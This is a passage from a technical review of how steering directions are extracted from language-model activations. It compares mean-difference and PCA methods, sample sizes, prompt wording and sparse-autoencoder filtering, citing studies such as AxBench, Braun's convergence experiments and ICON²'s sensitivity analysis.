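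Later results suggest that the gap between PC1 and the mean difference might be much smaller when PC1 keeps the average shift. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compute this version of PC1 by subtracting the average negative activation from every positive activation and taking the main direction without further centring. They rescale every steering vector to length one and choose from the same range of strengths for all methods. On Gemma-2-9B, this PC1 scored 78.4 for expressing emotions, against 78.9 for the mean difference. The scores were 75.8 and 77.2 for personality traits, and 79.9 and 84.8 on a truthfulness test. The mean difference still came first, but by less than five points instead of the twenty or more that Im and Li often found. The two studies use different models and tasks, so this is only indirect evidence.

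Xu and colleagues used steering to make two models more truthful and measured their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. PCA clearly did better on Llama-3.1-8B, raising accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the mean difference raised it to 56.8%. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the mean difference was slightly ahead, at 60.1% against 59.2%. They don't say which of EasySteer's two PCA options they used, though knowing this would help explain the result.

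### AxBench

In the largest comparison, *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering and detection methods on 500 concepts, using two Gemma models at two layers each and 144 training texts per concept. For detection, they measured how often a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The researchers combined the three ratings so that a low score on any of them pulled down the total.

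| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Reading method of Zou and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The mean difference does much better on both measures. Scale is a less likely explanation because Wu and colleagues give all three vectors a length of one and tune the strength separately. But neither PCA method is the one in ICON². The method labelled PCA uses only the positive texts and centres them, so it finds the main way in which texts containing a concept differ from one another, which need not be the concept itself.

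Wu and colleagues' version of Zou and colleagues' method draws both members of each pair at random from the full set of activations, which makes centring harmless but weakens the signal. If positive and negative activations are equally common, about half the pairs are both positive or both negative and contain no information about the average shift. The members also come from different texts, so their topics don't cancel as they largely do in ICON². AxBench doesn't measure how much this adds to S.

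Some of the mean difference's detection score may also come from detecting which model wrote each text. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the positive texts, while the negative ones came from the Gemma model they planned to steer. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, which they attribute to statistical biases in generated text. None of the steering vectors in the table was very effective, whereas asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894.

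### When PCA has the advantage

PCA is most useful when the researcher doesn't know which member of a pair is positive. The mean difference is then close to zero, while uncentred PC1 can still find the direction of the shift. Wu and colleagues call it impressive that PCA beat chance at all without labels.

Wrong labels are a milder version of the same problem. Reversing the labels on a random 10% of pairs shrinks the mean difference to 80% of its length, and reversing 30% shrinks it to 40%. Its expected direction stays the same, but noise affects it more. Uncentred PC1 doesn't change, while centred PC1 improves because the errors leave part of the average shift in the data after centring. In the worked example with m = (3, 0), reversing 10% of the labels reduces the angle between centred PC1 and m from 67.5 degrees to about 43 degrees.

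PCA could also help if a contrast shifts activations one way for some requests and the opposite way for others. These shifts would partly cancel in the mean difference, but PC1 could still identify the line along which both groups move. To interpret that line as a preference direction, a researcher would have to explain why the good prompt makes some responses worse.

None of these advantages matters much for ICON². Chen and colleagues wrote the prompts, so they know which member of each pair is positive, and nobody can mislabel a pair by accident. They could calculate the mean difference instead, which would also give the direction a sign.

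### Contrastive covariance

Any incidental feature that differs consistently between the two sides becomes part of the mean difference m, and better labels can't fix this. Xenos and colleagues propose removing such features by comparing the target concept with other concepts. Their method starts with the difference between the average activation for the target and the average over all concepts, and uses eigenvectors only to filter it.

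For each concept c, they calculate a scatter matrix around the overall average:

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

Here Σ_c is the covariance within the concept, and δ_c is the distance of its average from the overall one. This has the same form as S + mmᵀ, so the matrix includes the average shift. They then subtract the scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight r:

A = S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

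The top eigenvectors of A are directions along which activations vary a lot for the target concept and little for the others. The steering vector is the projection of δ_target onto the span of the top k eigenvectors. If topic or writing style varies just as much in the other concepts, the subtraction in A removes that variation from the span.

Xenos and colleagues tested this on ten AxBench concepts by choosing training examples so that about 90% came from a single, incidental topic. The unfiltered direction then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the filter, the cosine was 0.07 and the score was 0.543. Removing the topic direction by hand, which requires knowing what it is, gave a score of 0.583. In their main comparison, the filtered vectors beat every other steering method on three models and four sets of tasks,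 although the researchers tuned k and r for each concept. When 23 people rated a sample of responses from five of the methods, their ratings put the methods in the same order as the judge model's.

The filter can remove an incidental feature only if other concepts contain it too. In the planted test, topic also varied among the other concepts, so the method could detect it as a shared feature. The incidental features in ICON² may be harder to detect. The word "helpless" appears only in the helpfulness contrast, so if it has an unusual effect on the activations, the honesty and harmlessness prompts provide no scatter in that direction to subtract. Separating helpfulness from the word would require several differently worded helpfulness prompts.

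## How many instructions are needed

Researchers estimate the average shift m and the covariance matrix S from a sample of N instructions. Because of sampling error, a different sample would give a slightly different direction. Zou and colleagues recommend as few as 5 stimuli, while Chen and colleagues use 1,024 instructions. The number needed depends on how much the difference vectors vary and on whether the researcher averages them or takes PC1.

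### Sampling error in the mean difference

Let m now be the true shift, the average difference vector over all requests of the kind the researcher cares about. Each observed difference vector is m plus noise, where the noise is the part of the prompts' effect that is specific to that request. Averaging N difference vectors leaves m unchanged and shrinks the noise. If the requests are independent, the averaged noise has a squared length of about trace(S)/N, where trace(S) is the total noise variance over all dimensions.

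In thousands of dimensions, random noise is usually almost perpendicular to m. The estimate is then the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides are m and the averaged noise, so

cos(estimate, m) ≈ ‖m‖ / √(‖m‖² + trace(S)/N) = 1 / √(1 + r/N)

Here r is the total noise variance divided by the squared length of the true shift. With r = 20, the cosine is about 0.71 for 20 instructions, 0.91 for 100 and 0.98 for 500, so most of the increase comes from the first 100 instructions. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 9r instructions, and reaching 0.99 takes about 49r.

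The true shift m is unknown, but a researcher can estimate the computed direction's cosine with it by computing the direction twice, from two sets of N instructions with none in common. Both estimates contain noise, so the cosine between them is about 1/(1 + r/N), the square of each one's cosine with m. If two sets of 100 instructions give directions with a cosine of 0.81, each direction has a cosine of about 0.9 with m.

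r varies between behaviours. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared the lengths of individual difference vectors with the length of their average for 36 behaviours. A typical difference vector was about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Since the squared length of a difference vector is on average ‖m‖² + trace(S), r is roughly 3 for the easiest behaviours and at least 15 for the hardest. By the formula, a cosine of 0.95 then takes about 28 pairs for the easiest and 140 or more for the hardest.

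### The detection threshold for PC1

A direction is harder to estimate with PC1 than with the average, because PC1 doesn't use the sign of each difference. When there are few vectors in many dimensions, the sample variance is also large along some directions by chance. Suppose the prompts have no effect on average and the noise has variance σ² in each of 4,096 dimensions. In a sample of 100 difference vectors, the variance along PC1 will still be about 55σ².

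A real shift has to stand out against these accidents. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the standard result for data with one true direction and equal noise everywhere else. Applied to uncentred PC1, it requires

‖m‖² > σ² √(d/N)

where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 4,096 and N = 100, the square root is 6.4, so the squared shift must exceed 6.4 times the noise variance in a single dimension. At or below the threshold, PC1 is asymptotically orthogonal to the true direction, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) puts it. In other words, as d and N grow together, their cosine tends to zero.

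The mean difference has no such threshold. With 100 instructions and a squared shift of exactly 6.4σ², r is 4,096/6.4 = 640, and the formula gives a cosine of 1/√7.4, or about 0.37. That is a poor estimate, but PC1 from the same instructions carries almost no signal.

Above the threshold, the same theory gives

cos²(PC1, m) ≈ (1 − (t/‖m‖²)²) / (1 + r/N)

where t is the threshold, σ²√(d/N). The denominator is the one for the mean difference, so the numerator is the extra price of using PC1. If the squared shift is twice the threshold, the numerator is 0.75 and PC1's cosine is 87% of the mean difference's. If it is ten times the threshold, the difference is half a percent.

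The threshold is less abrupt in practice than in theory. For a fixed number of dimensions and samples, *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) describes only a rising probability of losing the true direction. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) sets out the general pattern that PC1 is reliable when d is small compared with N times the variance along the leading direction. More instructions can therefore compensate for a weaker shift.

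These results suggest that the threshold is rarely a problem for uncentred PC1. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 instructions, it matters only if r is 640 or more, and Braun's ratios suggest that r is far below that for most behaviours. The threshold matters more for centred PC1, whose only signal is the variation in how strongly the prompts affect different requests.

Suppose that r is 20, the noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions, and the strength of the prompts' effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 30% of its average. The approximate cosines with m are then:

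| Instructions | Mean difference | Centred PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Uncentred PC1 would be almost as good as the mean difference here, or very slightly better. Centred PC1 needs about 1,000 instructions to get as close to m as the mean difference does with 100. If Chen and colleagues centred their differences, they may have needed their large feature dataset, which would have been more than enough for a mean difference.

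### Unequal noise and similar instructions

Both calculations underestimate how many instructions are needed with real activations. The PC1 threshold assumes what *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) calls isotropic noise, meaning noise with the same variance in every direction. Real noise varies unevenly because requests differ in topic, length and difficulty, and the prompts' effect can vary much more along a few directions related to these differences than along the rest.

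The formula for the mean difference remains fairly accurate when noise is uneven across directions because it depends only on the total noise, although the result varies more from sample to sample when a few directions dominate. PC1 is more sensitive to uneven noise. If the same total noise occupied only 400 dimensions instead of 4,096, the noise in each would be about ten times larger, and the threshold would be about three times higher. A larger sample can't correct a PC1 that points mostly along an incidental feature, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

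Similar instructions are a separate problem. The formulas count independent instructions, but ten requests for a cake recipe tell the researcher less than ten unrelated requests. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

effective N = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where the instructions come in groups of k, and ρ is the correlation of the noise within a group. For example, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, combined 20 questions with five positive and five negative prompts for each behaviour. This makes 200 examples, or 100 pairs, but each question appears in five of the pairs. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 pairs are worth about 33 independent ones. If the noise depends entirely on the question, they are worth 20.

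Chen and colleagues drew their 1,024 instructions at random from Alpaca, so all of them help estimate the average shift for Alpaca requests. They are less useful for finding a direction that holds for every kind of request. The sample of prompts is much smaller, with one opposed pair per criterion, and adding instructions does not reduce the error from the choice of pair.

### Braun's convergence experiment

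Braun tested how quickly a direction stabilises as the number of examples grows. The experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and multiple-choice datasets for 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each contrasting pair was one question with two different answers filled in. The direction was the mean difference in activations at layer 13, not the first principal component.

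For each behaviour, Braun calculated a reference direction from 500 pairs. Braun then drew 25 random subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, and compared each subset's mean difference with the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough for a stable direction and used 250 in the other experiments.

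These cosines are slightly too high because Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs that defined the reference, so the two directions share some of their noise. With r = 20 and a subset of 150 pairs, the expected cosine is 0.96 with a reference that contains the subset, 0.92 with a separate reference of 500 pairs, and 0.94 with the true shift. The inflation grows as the signal weakens. If the two answers made no consistent difference, a subset of 150 would still have a cosine of about 0.55 with the reference, and the cosine would rise to 1 as the subset grew to all 500 pairs.

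The same caution applies to a shorter report on this research, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025). It states that directions computed from 5 to 30 samples vary widely, while those from 200 to 500 samples have cosines above 0.99 with one another. The datasets contain 1,000 samples each, so two random draws of 500 would have about half their samples in common. Even without overlap, two sets of 250 would have an expected cosine of about 0.99 if r is 3, but only 0.94 if r is 15.

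The direction converged much faster for some behaviours than for others. Braun linked this to directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual difference vectors and their mean. When agreement was high, small subsets gave nearly the same direction as the reference.

This link is almost mathematically necessary, because agreement and speed of convergence both depend on r. A single difference vector is a sample of size one, so its expected cosine with m is about 1/√(1 + r), which is 0.5 when r is 3 and 0.25 when r is 15. A researcher can therefore use agreement in a small pilot sample to estimate how many instructions the full extraction will need.

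Braun also found that behaviours with high agreement were easier to steer, which doesn't follow from arithmetic. Steering them had a larger average effect and backfired less often. Depending on the behaviour, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on 3% to 50% of questions. Braun interprets scattered difference vectors as a sign that no single direction represents the behaviour well. If so, adding examples gives a better estimate of the average difference vector, but that average still describes few of the examples.

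The mean difference converges with even fewer pairs for opposed instructions than for answer letters. In the setup closest to ICON², Braun put contrasting instructions before the question and left the answer blank. Most behaviours passed 0.95 agreement with only 10 pairs, which implies an r of about 1. If the ICON² prompts behave similarly, a mean difference from 1,024 instructions would have almost no sampling error. But the high agreement may partly reflect the wording that every pair shares.

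### Data size and steering strength

Sampling error also affects how strongly a researcher can steer a model. Bas and Novak extracted mean differences for 50 behaviours from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included personality traits, personas such as a pirate, formatting habits and impersonations of public figures. They varied the number of examples used to compute each direction, steered the model with coefficients from 1 to 10, and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses.

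Bas and Novak conclude that about 10 examples are enough to capture a direction, while 100 or more allow stronger steering. Directions from small datasets worked best at low steering coefficients, but those from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose, and the text quality collapsed at a higher coefficient. They plot this pattern for only one behaviour, a vegan persona, and their examples reuse the same 20 questions, so these numbers may not carry over to other cases.

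The geometry plausibly explains the pattern. Adding a mean difference to an activation moves it along the true shift and also sideways, along the leftover noise. The sideways movement is √(r/N) times the intended one. With r = 20, that ratio is 1.4 if the direction comes from 10 examples and 0.45 if it comes from 100. A researcher with 100 examples can therefore steer about three times as hard as one with 10 for the same sideways movement.

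This would also explain why Bas and Novak found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples. Leftover noise lengthens the average vector, so a long difference vector may simply be noisy. With r = 20, a vector from 100 examples would be 37% shorter than one from 10, even though the true shift is the same. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relation between the size of the difference and the success of steering (correlation −0.045). This is compatible with Braun's result, because directional agreement measures the consistency of the difference vectors and not their length.

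Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model*, directly measured how the amount of data affects the steered text. They extracted or trained steering methods on 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled texts per concept and compared the improvements with those from the full set of 144. The mean difference kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few texts, while several methods that learn their intervention through training needed more. They also tested the PC1 reading method of Zou and colleagues. Their results table for the smaller of two Gemma models includes the mean difference but not PC1, because it leaves out methods that improved the combined score by less than 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 2. PC1's effect with the full data was therefore too small in that setting to show much about how many examples it would need.

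### What the estimate converges to

As N grows, the mean difference converges to m, and PC1 converges to the leading eigenvector of whichever matrix the researcher chose. Neither limit has to be a preference direction. Suppose m is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one reflecting what people prefer and one coming from the wording of the prompts. With r = 20, the cosine between the mean difference and the preference part is 0.65 for 100 instructions, 0.70 for 1,024, and 0.71 for unlimited instructions, even though the cosine between repeated estimates approaches 1.

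A high cosine between repeated estimates is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built each emotion direction in a speech model twice, using separate halves of a group of ten speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60, so a different emotion was almost as close as the same emotion from other voices. For "happy" and "surprise", the gap was only 0.01. The directions for different emotions looked more alike when all ten speakers were used for each one, and about a third of that apparent similarity came from the shared voices.

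ICON² uses the same system prompts with every instruction, so agreement between the directions from two separate sets of Alpaca instructions shows only that the extraction is stable for those system prompts.

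## How the choice of instructions and prompts changes the direction

Chen and colleagues recomputed their directions from other sets of instructions, keeping the same eight system prompts, and the directions barely changed.

### The ICON² sensitivity analysis

Chen and colleagues compared each new set of directions with the directions computed from the whole Alpaca dataset, which has about 52,000 instructions. To test the effect of size, they drew random samples of 1,000 and 10,000 instructions from Alpaca. To test the effect of the source, they used ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online, and UltraChat, a set of conversations written by a model. They calculated the cosine similarity between the new direction and the full-Alpaca direction at each layer where they steer, which in their main experiments means layers 10 to 20.

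| Compared with all of Alpaca | Mean cosine | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Alpaca instructions | 0.9987 | 0.9993 | 0.9981 |
| 10,000 Alpaca instructions | 0.9996 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 |
| ShareGPT | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| UltraChat | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |

The lowest value, 0.9981, corresponds to an angle of only 3.5 degrees. Chen and colleagues conclude that the extraction is "highly robust" to the size and type of the feature dataset.

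The paper doesn't name the model or the criterion behind these numbers, or give the sizes of the ShareGPT and UltraChat sets. In the table, 10,000 instructions from Alpaca itself agree slightly less well with the full dataset than those from ShareGPT and UltraChat do. Sampling error could account for this if the other two sets were much larger. Either way, the source of the instructions makes very little difference.

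The result for 1,000 instructions is unsurprising given the sampling error of a mean difference. A cosine of 0.9987 with the direction from the full dataset corresponds to an r of about 2.7, where r is the total noise variance divided by the squared length of the average shift. This is close to the value for the most easily steered behaviours in Braun's experiments. Uncentred PC1 would behave similarly.

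Chen and colleagues also ran a significance test, which adds little. For each entry of the direction, they compared its values across the controlled layers with the reference values using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one group of numbers tends to be larger than another. The smallest p-value for any entry was 0.174 with 1,000 Alpaca instructions and at least 0.24 with the other datasets, so no difference was significant at the 0.05 level.

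The test assumes that the two groups are independent. If they were independent samples from the same distribution, about 200 of the 4,096 entries in a Llama3-8B direction would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. None did, which suggests that the two groups are near copies of each other, as the cosines already show. The test also ignores which layer each value comes from, so swapping the new directions for layers 10 and 20 would leave every p-value the same.

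As a last, practical check, Chen and colleagues built two datasets of 20,000 preference pairs, one using directions from 1,000 Alpaca instructions and the other using directions from all of Alpaca, and trained a model on each. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline's. After an adjustment for answer length, the model won 17.88% of comparisons with directions from 1,000 instructions and 18.01% with directions from all of Alpaca, a difference of about one prompt. The raw win rates were 13.22% and 13.29%. The model was probably Llama3-8B, because the scores for all of Alpaca match those that Chen and colleagues report elsewhere for Llama3-8B trained on 20,000 pairs. They didn't repeat this check with ShareGPT or UltraChat.

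All three sources consist largely of ordinary requests to an assistant, and the two main models had already trained on UltraChat conversations. None concentrates on dangerous requests, where the difference between a "harmless" and a "harmful" assistant should matter most. The harmlessness direction might change more if the researchers extracted it from such requests.

### Preference, wording and instructions

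To see what these cosines can and can't establish, it helps to write each difference vector as a sum:

vᵢ = p + w + eᵢ

- **p** is the preference shift, the change in the activation caused by the quality the prompts ask for. For the helpfulness prompts, it might reflect the model preparing to give a useful answer.
- **w** is the wording shift, the change caused by anything else that differs between the two prompts, such as an unusual word, a harsher tone or a few extra tokens.
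- **eᵢ** is the instruction term, the part of the prompts' effect that is specific to request i. It averages to zero over all requests.

The average of N difference vectors is p + w plus the average of the instruction terms, which shrinks as N grows. The wording shift w doesn't shrink, because the same two prompts come before every request. Using 50 times as many requests, or taking them from ShareGPT instead of Alpaca, doesn't remove it.

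Suppose p and w are perpendicular, the squared length of p + w is 10, and the instruction terms have a total variance of 30, so r is 3. The table shows how the mean difference would behave for different mixtures of preference and wording. The second column compares a direction from 1,000 instructions with one from a very large set. The third compares directions from two pairs of prompts with the same meaning but unrelated wording shifts of equal length, using enough instructions to make sampling error negligible.

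| Preference's share of the squared length | Cosine after changing the instructions | Cosine after changing the prompts | Cosine with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9985 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.9985 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.9985 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0% | 0.9985 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the instructions gives the same cosine in every row, almost exactly the 0.9987 that Chen and colleagues report. A direction that is 10% preference, which lies 72 degrees from p, would pass their test as easily as one that is 90% preference, and a direction with no preference in it would also pass.

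Changing the prompts, on the other hand, gives a different cosine in each row:

cos(first pair, second pair) = ‖p‖² / (‖p‖² + ‖w‖²)

This is also the square of the cosine between either direction and p. A researcher can't observe p directly, but under these assumptions two pairs of prompts are enough to estimate how close the directions are to it. One pair isn't enough, because adding any vector to p and subtracting it from w leaves the difference vectors unchanged.

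The assumptions are optimistic. Two helpfulness prompts might both use the phrase "You are a ... assistant", and two unhelpfulness prompts might both ask for behaviour that developers train chat models to avoid. Their wording shifts would then have something in common, which would raise the cosine and make the directions look closer to p than they are. Also, p represents only the model's response to the meaning of "helpful", which may not match what people prefer.

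Still, the sensitivity analysis rules out that the directions depend on the topics or style of Alpaca requests, because ShareGPT and UltraChat should then have produced different ones. The high cosines suggest that these prompts have a similar average effect across three large collections of requests, provided that the directions reflect the average effect.

That proviso matters because Chen and colleagues may have centred the difference vectors. If they did, PC1 can capture the prompts' effect only if that effect is stronger for some requests than for others. Both the preference shift and the wording shift could vary in this way. For example, a strange word in the system prompt might affect the last token less when a long request comes between them. Since all the datasets contain both short and long requests, a centred PC1 could be stable across datasets and still mostly reflect the wording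 shift.

### Sample sensitivity

Yang and colleagues measure how much the success of steering depends on which examples the researcher happened to use, which they call sample sensitivity. For each of 50 concepts, they draw five subsets of 24 labelled texts, some that express the concept and some that don't. They build a steering intervention from each subset and test it on the same 20 prompts.

Yang and colleagues score the responses from 0 to 2 with the same combined rating as AxBench. They subtract the unsteered model's score to get the gain from steering, then calculate the standard deviation of the five gains for each concept. Sample sensitivity is the average of these standard deviations over all concepts. They fix the steering strength for each method and have the model always choose its most likely next token to keep out other sources of variation.

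The results for Gemma-2-2B, the smaller of the two models, include the two PCA methods from AxBench: PC1 of the positive texts and the reading method of Zou and colleagues.

| Method | Average gain | Sample sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.785 | 0 |
| A-PSR, a trained intervention | 0.628 | 0.119 |
| Mean difference | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| PC1 of the positive texts | 0.009 | 0.045 |
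| Reading method of Zou and colleagues | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| Mean difference with shuffled labels | −0.017 | 0.034 |

Steering with the reading method hardly changed the average score, so the choice of texts had little room to matter. As a result, the method looks more than twice as stable as A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength from token to token, when the two are compared on sample sensitivity alone. A-PSR's gain is about five times its sensitivity, while the reading method's gain is only a fourteenth of its sensitivity. The control with shuffled labels has a sensitivity of 0.034 even though its direction has no systematic connection to the concept. Yang and colleagues report gain and sensitivity together because low sensitivity can simply mean that steering had little effect.

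On the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, the gains were 0.209 for the mean difference, 0.059 for PC1 of the positive texts and 0.040 for the reading method, compared with 0.007 with shuffled labels. The PCA methods therefore had some effect there, but still much less than the mean difference.

Sample sensitivity also doesn't measure how much the directions changed. Five directions could produce the same gain while pointing different ways, and nearly identical directions could produce different gains if the text quality is close to collapsing. To measure the change in direction, a researcher needs the cosines that Chen and colleagues report.

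The two tests share a limitation. When Yang and colleagues draw a new subset, they change the texts but keep the description of the concept and the templates a model used to write them. If those templates give all the positive texts the same awkward style, every subset will contain it, and the test would miss the problem, although it would detect an accident that affects only a few texts.

### Filtering with a sparse autoencoder

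Researchers can try to remove irrelevant features from the examples they have instead of collecting more. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights are called latents, and most are zero for any given activation. Ideally, each dictionary entry stands for one recognisable feature, such as legal language or text about cooking. The dictionary that Zhao and colleagues use for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 entries, 32 times as many as the activations have dimensions.

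Their method has four steps:

1. Run the positive and negative examples through the model, and convert each activation into latents.
2. Average each latent over the positive examples and over the negative ones, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences, and set all the others to zero.
4. Rebuild the activations from the remaining latents, and calculate the concept direction from the rebuilt versions.

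The autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly. Zhao and colleagues add the error back to the rebuilt activation, so the filter doesn't remove any irrelevant features in that error.

For the mean difference, this is equivalent to writing m as a sum over the dictionary entries and dropping the small terms:

m = Σⱼ Δⱼ dⱼ + the difference in leftover error

Here dⱼ is dictionary entry j, and Δⱼ is the difference in its average latent between the positive and negative examples. The filter could reduce the instruction terms. If a few more positive than negative examples happen to mention cooking, the cooking latent will have a small Δ, and the filter will probably drop it.

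The filter is unlikely to remove the wording shift, because it keeps whatever best distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones. If the filter were applied to ICON², a latent that responds strongly to the word "helpless" would be active in every negative run and inactive in every positive one, so it would be among the first latents kept. The method of Xenos and colleagues removes features that a concept shares with other concepts. It is more likely to remove an accidental difference that appears consistently across the examples, as long as that difference also appears with other concepts.

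Zhao and colleagues tested their filter on six concepts with multiple-choice datasets, using 50 prompts per concept. They define the success rate as the increase in the share of outputs that match the desired behaviour, so each prompt counts for 2 percentage points. They applied the filter to the mean difference and to linear probes, but not to PC1. The table gives the results for the mean difference at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B.

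| Concept | No filter | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
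| Average | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

Zhao and colleagues compare the unfiltered direction with the filter at its best k for each concept, and the filter does better on five of the six concepts. But the best of four noisy scores will often be higher than a single score by luck. With the same k for every concept, the average improvement is at most 3.7 points, and at k = 5,000 the filter does slightly worse than no filter.

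The results for linear probes are less favourable. The filter lowered their average success rate at all four values of k, from 17.3% to between 12.3% and 16.3%. For coordination with other AIs, the rate fell from 24% to 12% or less. Zhao and colleagues still count the probes as a success on four concepts, again by choosing the best k for each.

In a further experiment, they put the discarded latents back and amplified them up to 12 times. Steering with the mean difference generally became less successful as the amplification increased. This suggests that the discarded latents can harm steering when they are strong, but it doesn't establish how much they harmed it at their original strength.

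### Changing the prompts

Chen and colleagues come closest to varying the prompts when they compare versions of ICON² with different criteria. One version uses only the directions from the long "general" prompts, another uses only the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness directions, and the full method uses all four.

| Criteria | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 16.07% | 17.24% |
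| Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 18.63% | 19.13% |
| All four | 23.22% | 20.00% |

For Llama3-8B, the choice of prompts changed the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by up to 7 points, compared with 0.13 points for the choice between 1,000 instructions and all of Alpaca. The comparison is rough because the models used to compare prompts trained on the full dataset of preference pairs, while those in the sensitivity analysis trained on 20,000 pairs. Adding criteria also changes which instructions pass the filter and gives the method more candidate directions. Testing the effect of wording alone would require keeping the criterion the same and rephrasing its prompts, for instance by replacing "helpless" with "unhelpful".

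Braun varied the prompts more systematically, in a comparison of seven ways to produce a contrast for the same behaviour. Each adds one or more of three elements to a multiple-choice question:

- an answer that matches the behaviour on one side and an answer that doesn't on the other
- an instruction that encourages the behaviour on one side and discourages it on the other
- five worked examples that show the behaviour on one side and its opposite on the other

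The seven types are every combination of one or more of the three elements. For example, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, where the behaviour is a preference for immediate rewards. With answers alone, the two texts are identical until the final letter. With instructions alone, both texts end with the same unanswered question and differ only in what comes before it.

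Braun calculated mean differences for 36 behaviours using seven types of prompt, and tested every direction on the same kind of question, without added instructions or examples. The prompt types gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, but these directions steered the model about equally well. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one type of prompt also tended to be easy to steer with the others.

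Within a single type of prompt, the directions agree closely once there are enough questions. With answers alone, directions from 150 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference direction from the same type of prompt. A direction can therefore stay stable when the questions change but shift when the form of the contrast changes. Chen and colleagues tested only changes to the questions.

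Wording may not explain all of the change in direction, because the position where Braun reads the activation also varies. When the prompt includes an answer, Braun reads the activation at the answer token, where the two sides of the contrast have different letters. Otherwise, Braun reads it at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. The model may represent giving an answer differently from being about to give one, even if both involve the same preference. The directions from instructions alone and from worked examples alone are more comparable, because neither kind of prompt includes an answer to the question being asked.

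A preference shift p common to all seven types could explain why such different directions work about equally well. Suppose two directions are each an equal mixture of p and a wording shift, and the two wording shifts are unrelated. The cosine between the directions is 0.5, but a step of a given length along either one moves the activation equally far along p. If only movement along p affects the answer, the two directions will steer equally well. Equal steering doesn't prove that the directions share a preference shift, since different directions may also produce the same answer through different mechanisms.

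If the wording shifts are unrelated, averaging the directions from several prompt pairs should reduce them, just as averaging over requests reduces the instruction terms. When p and w have equal lengths, averaging about 9 pairs raises the cosine with p to 0.95. When p makes up only 10% of the squared length of the direction from one pair, reaching 0.95 takes about 83 pairs. ICON² uses one pair per criterion.

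## How wording and answer format can take over the direction

Researchers used PC1 of activation differences to look for truth before anyone used it to look for human preference. That work is a useful precedent because the questions had known answers, so the researchers could see when PC1 tracked something other than truth.

### PC1 as a search for truth

A language model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes even if its activations contain the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read the answer from the activations without using any labels. They turned each yes-no question into two texts that differ only at the end, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the last token's activation for each. Their PC1 method then has four steps:

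1. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
2. For each question, subtract the adjusted "No" activation from the adjusted "Yes" activation.
3. Compute PC1 of these differences.
4. Split the questions into two groups, above and below zero along PC1. One group gets the answer "yes" and the other gets "no".

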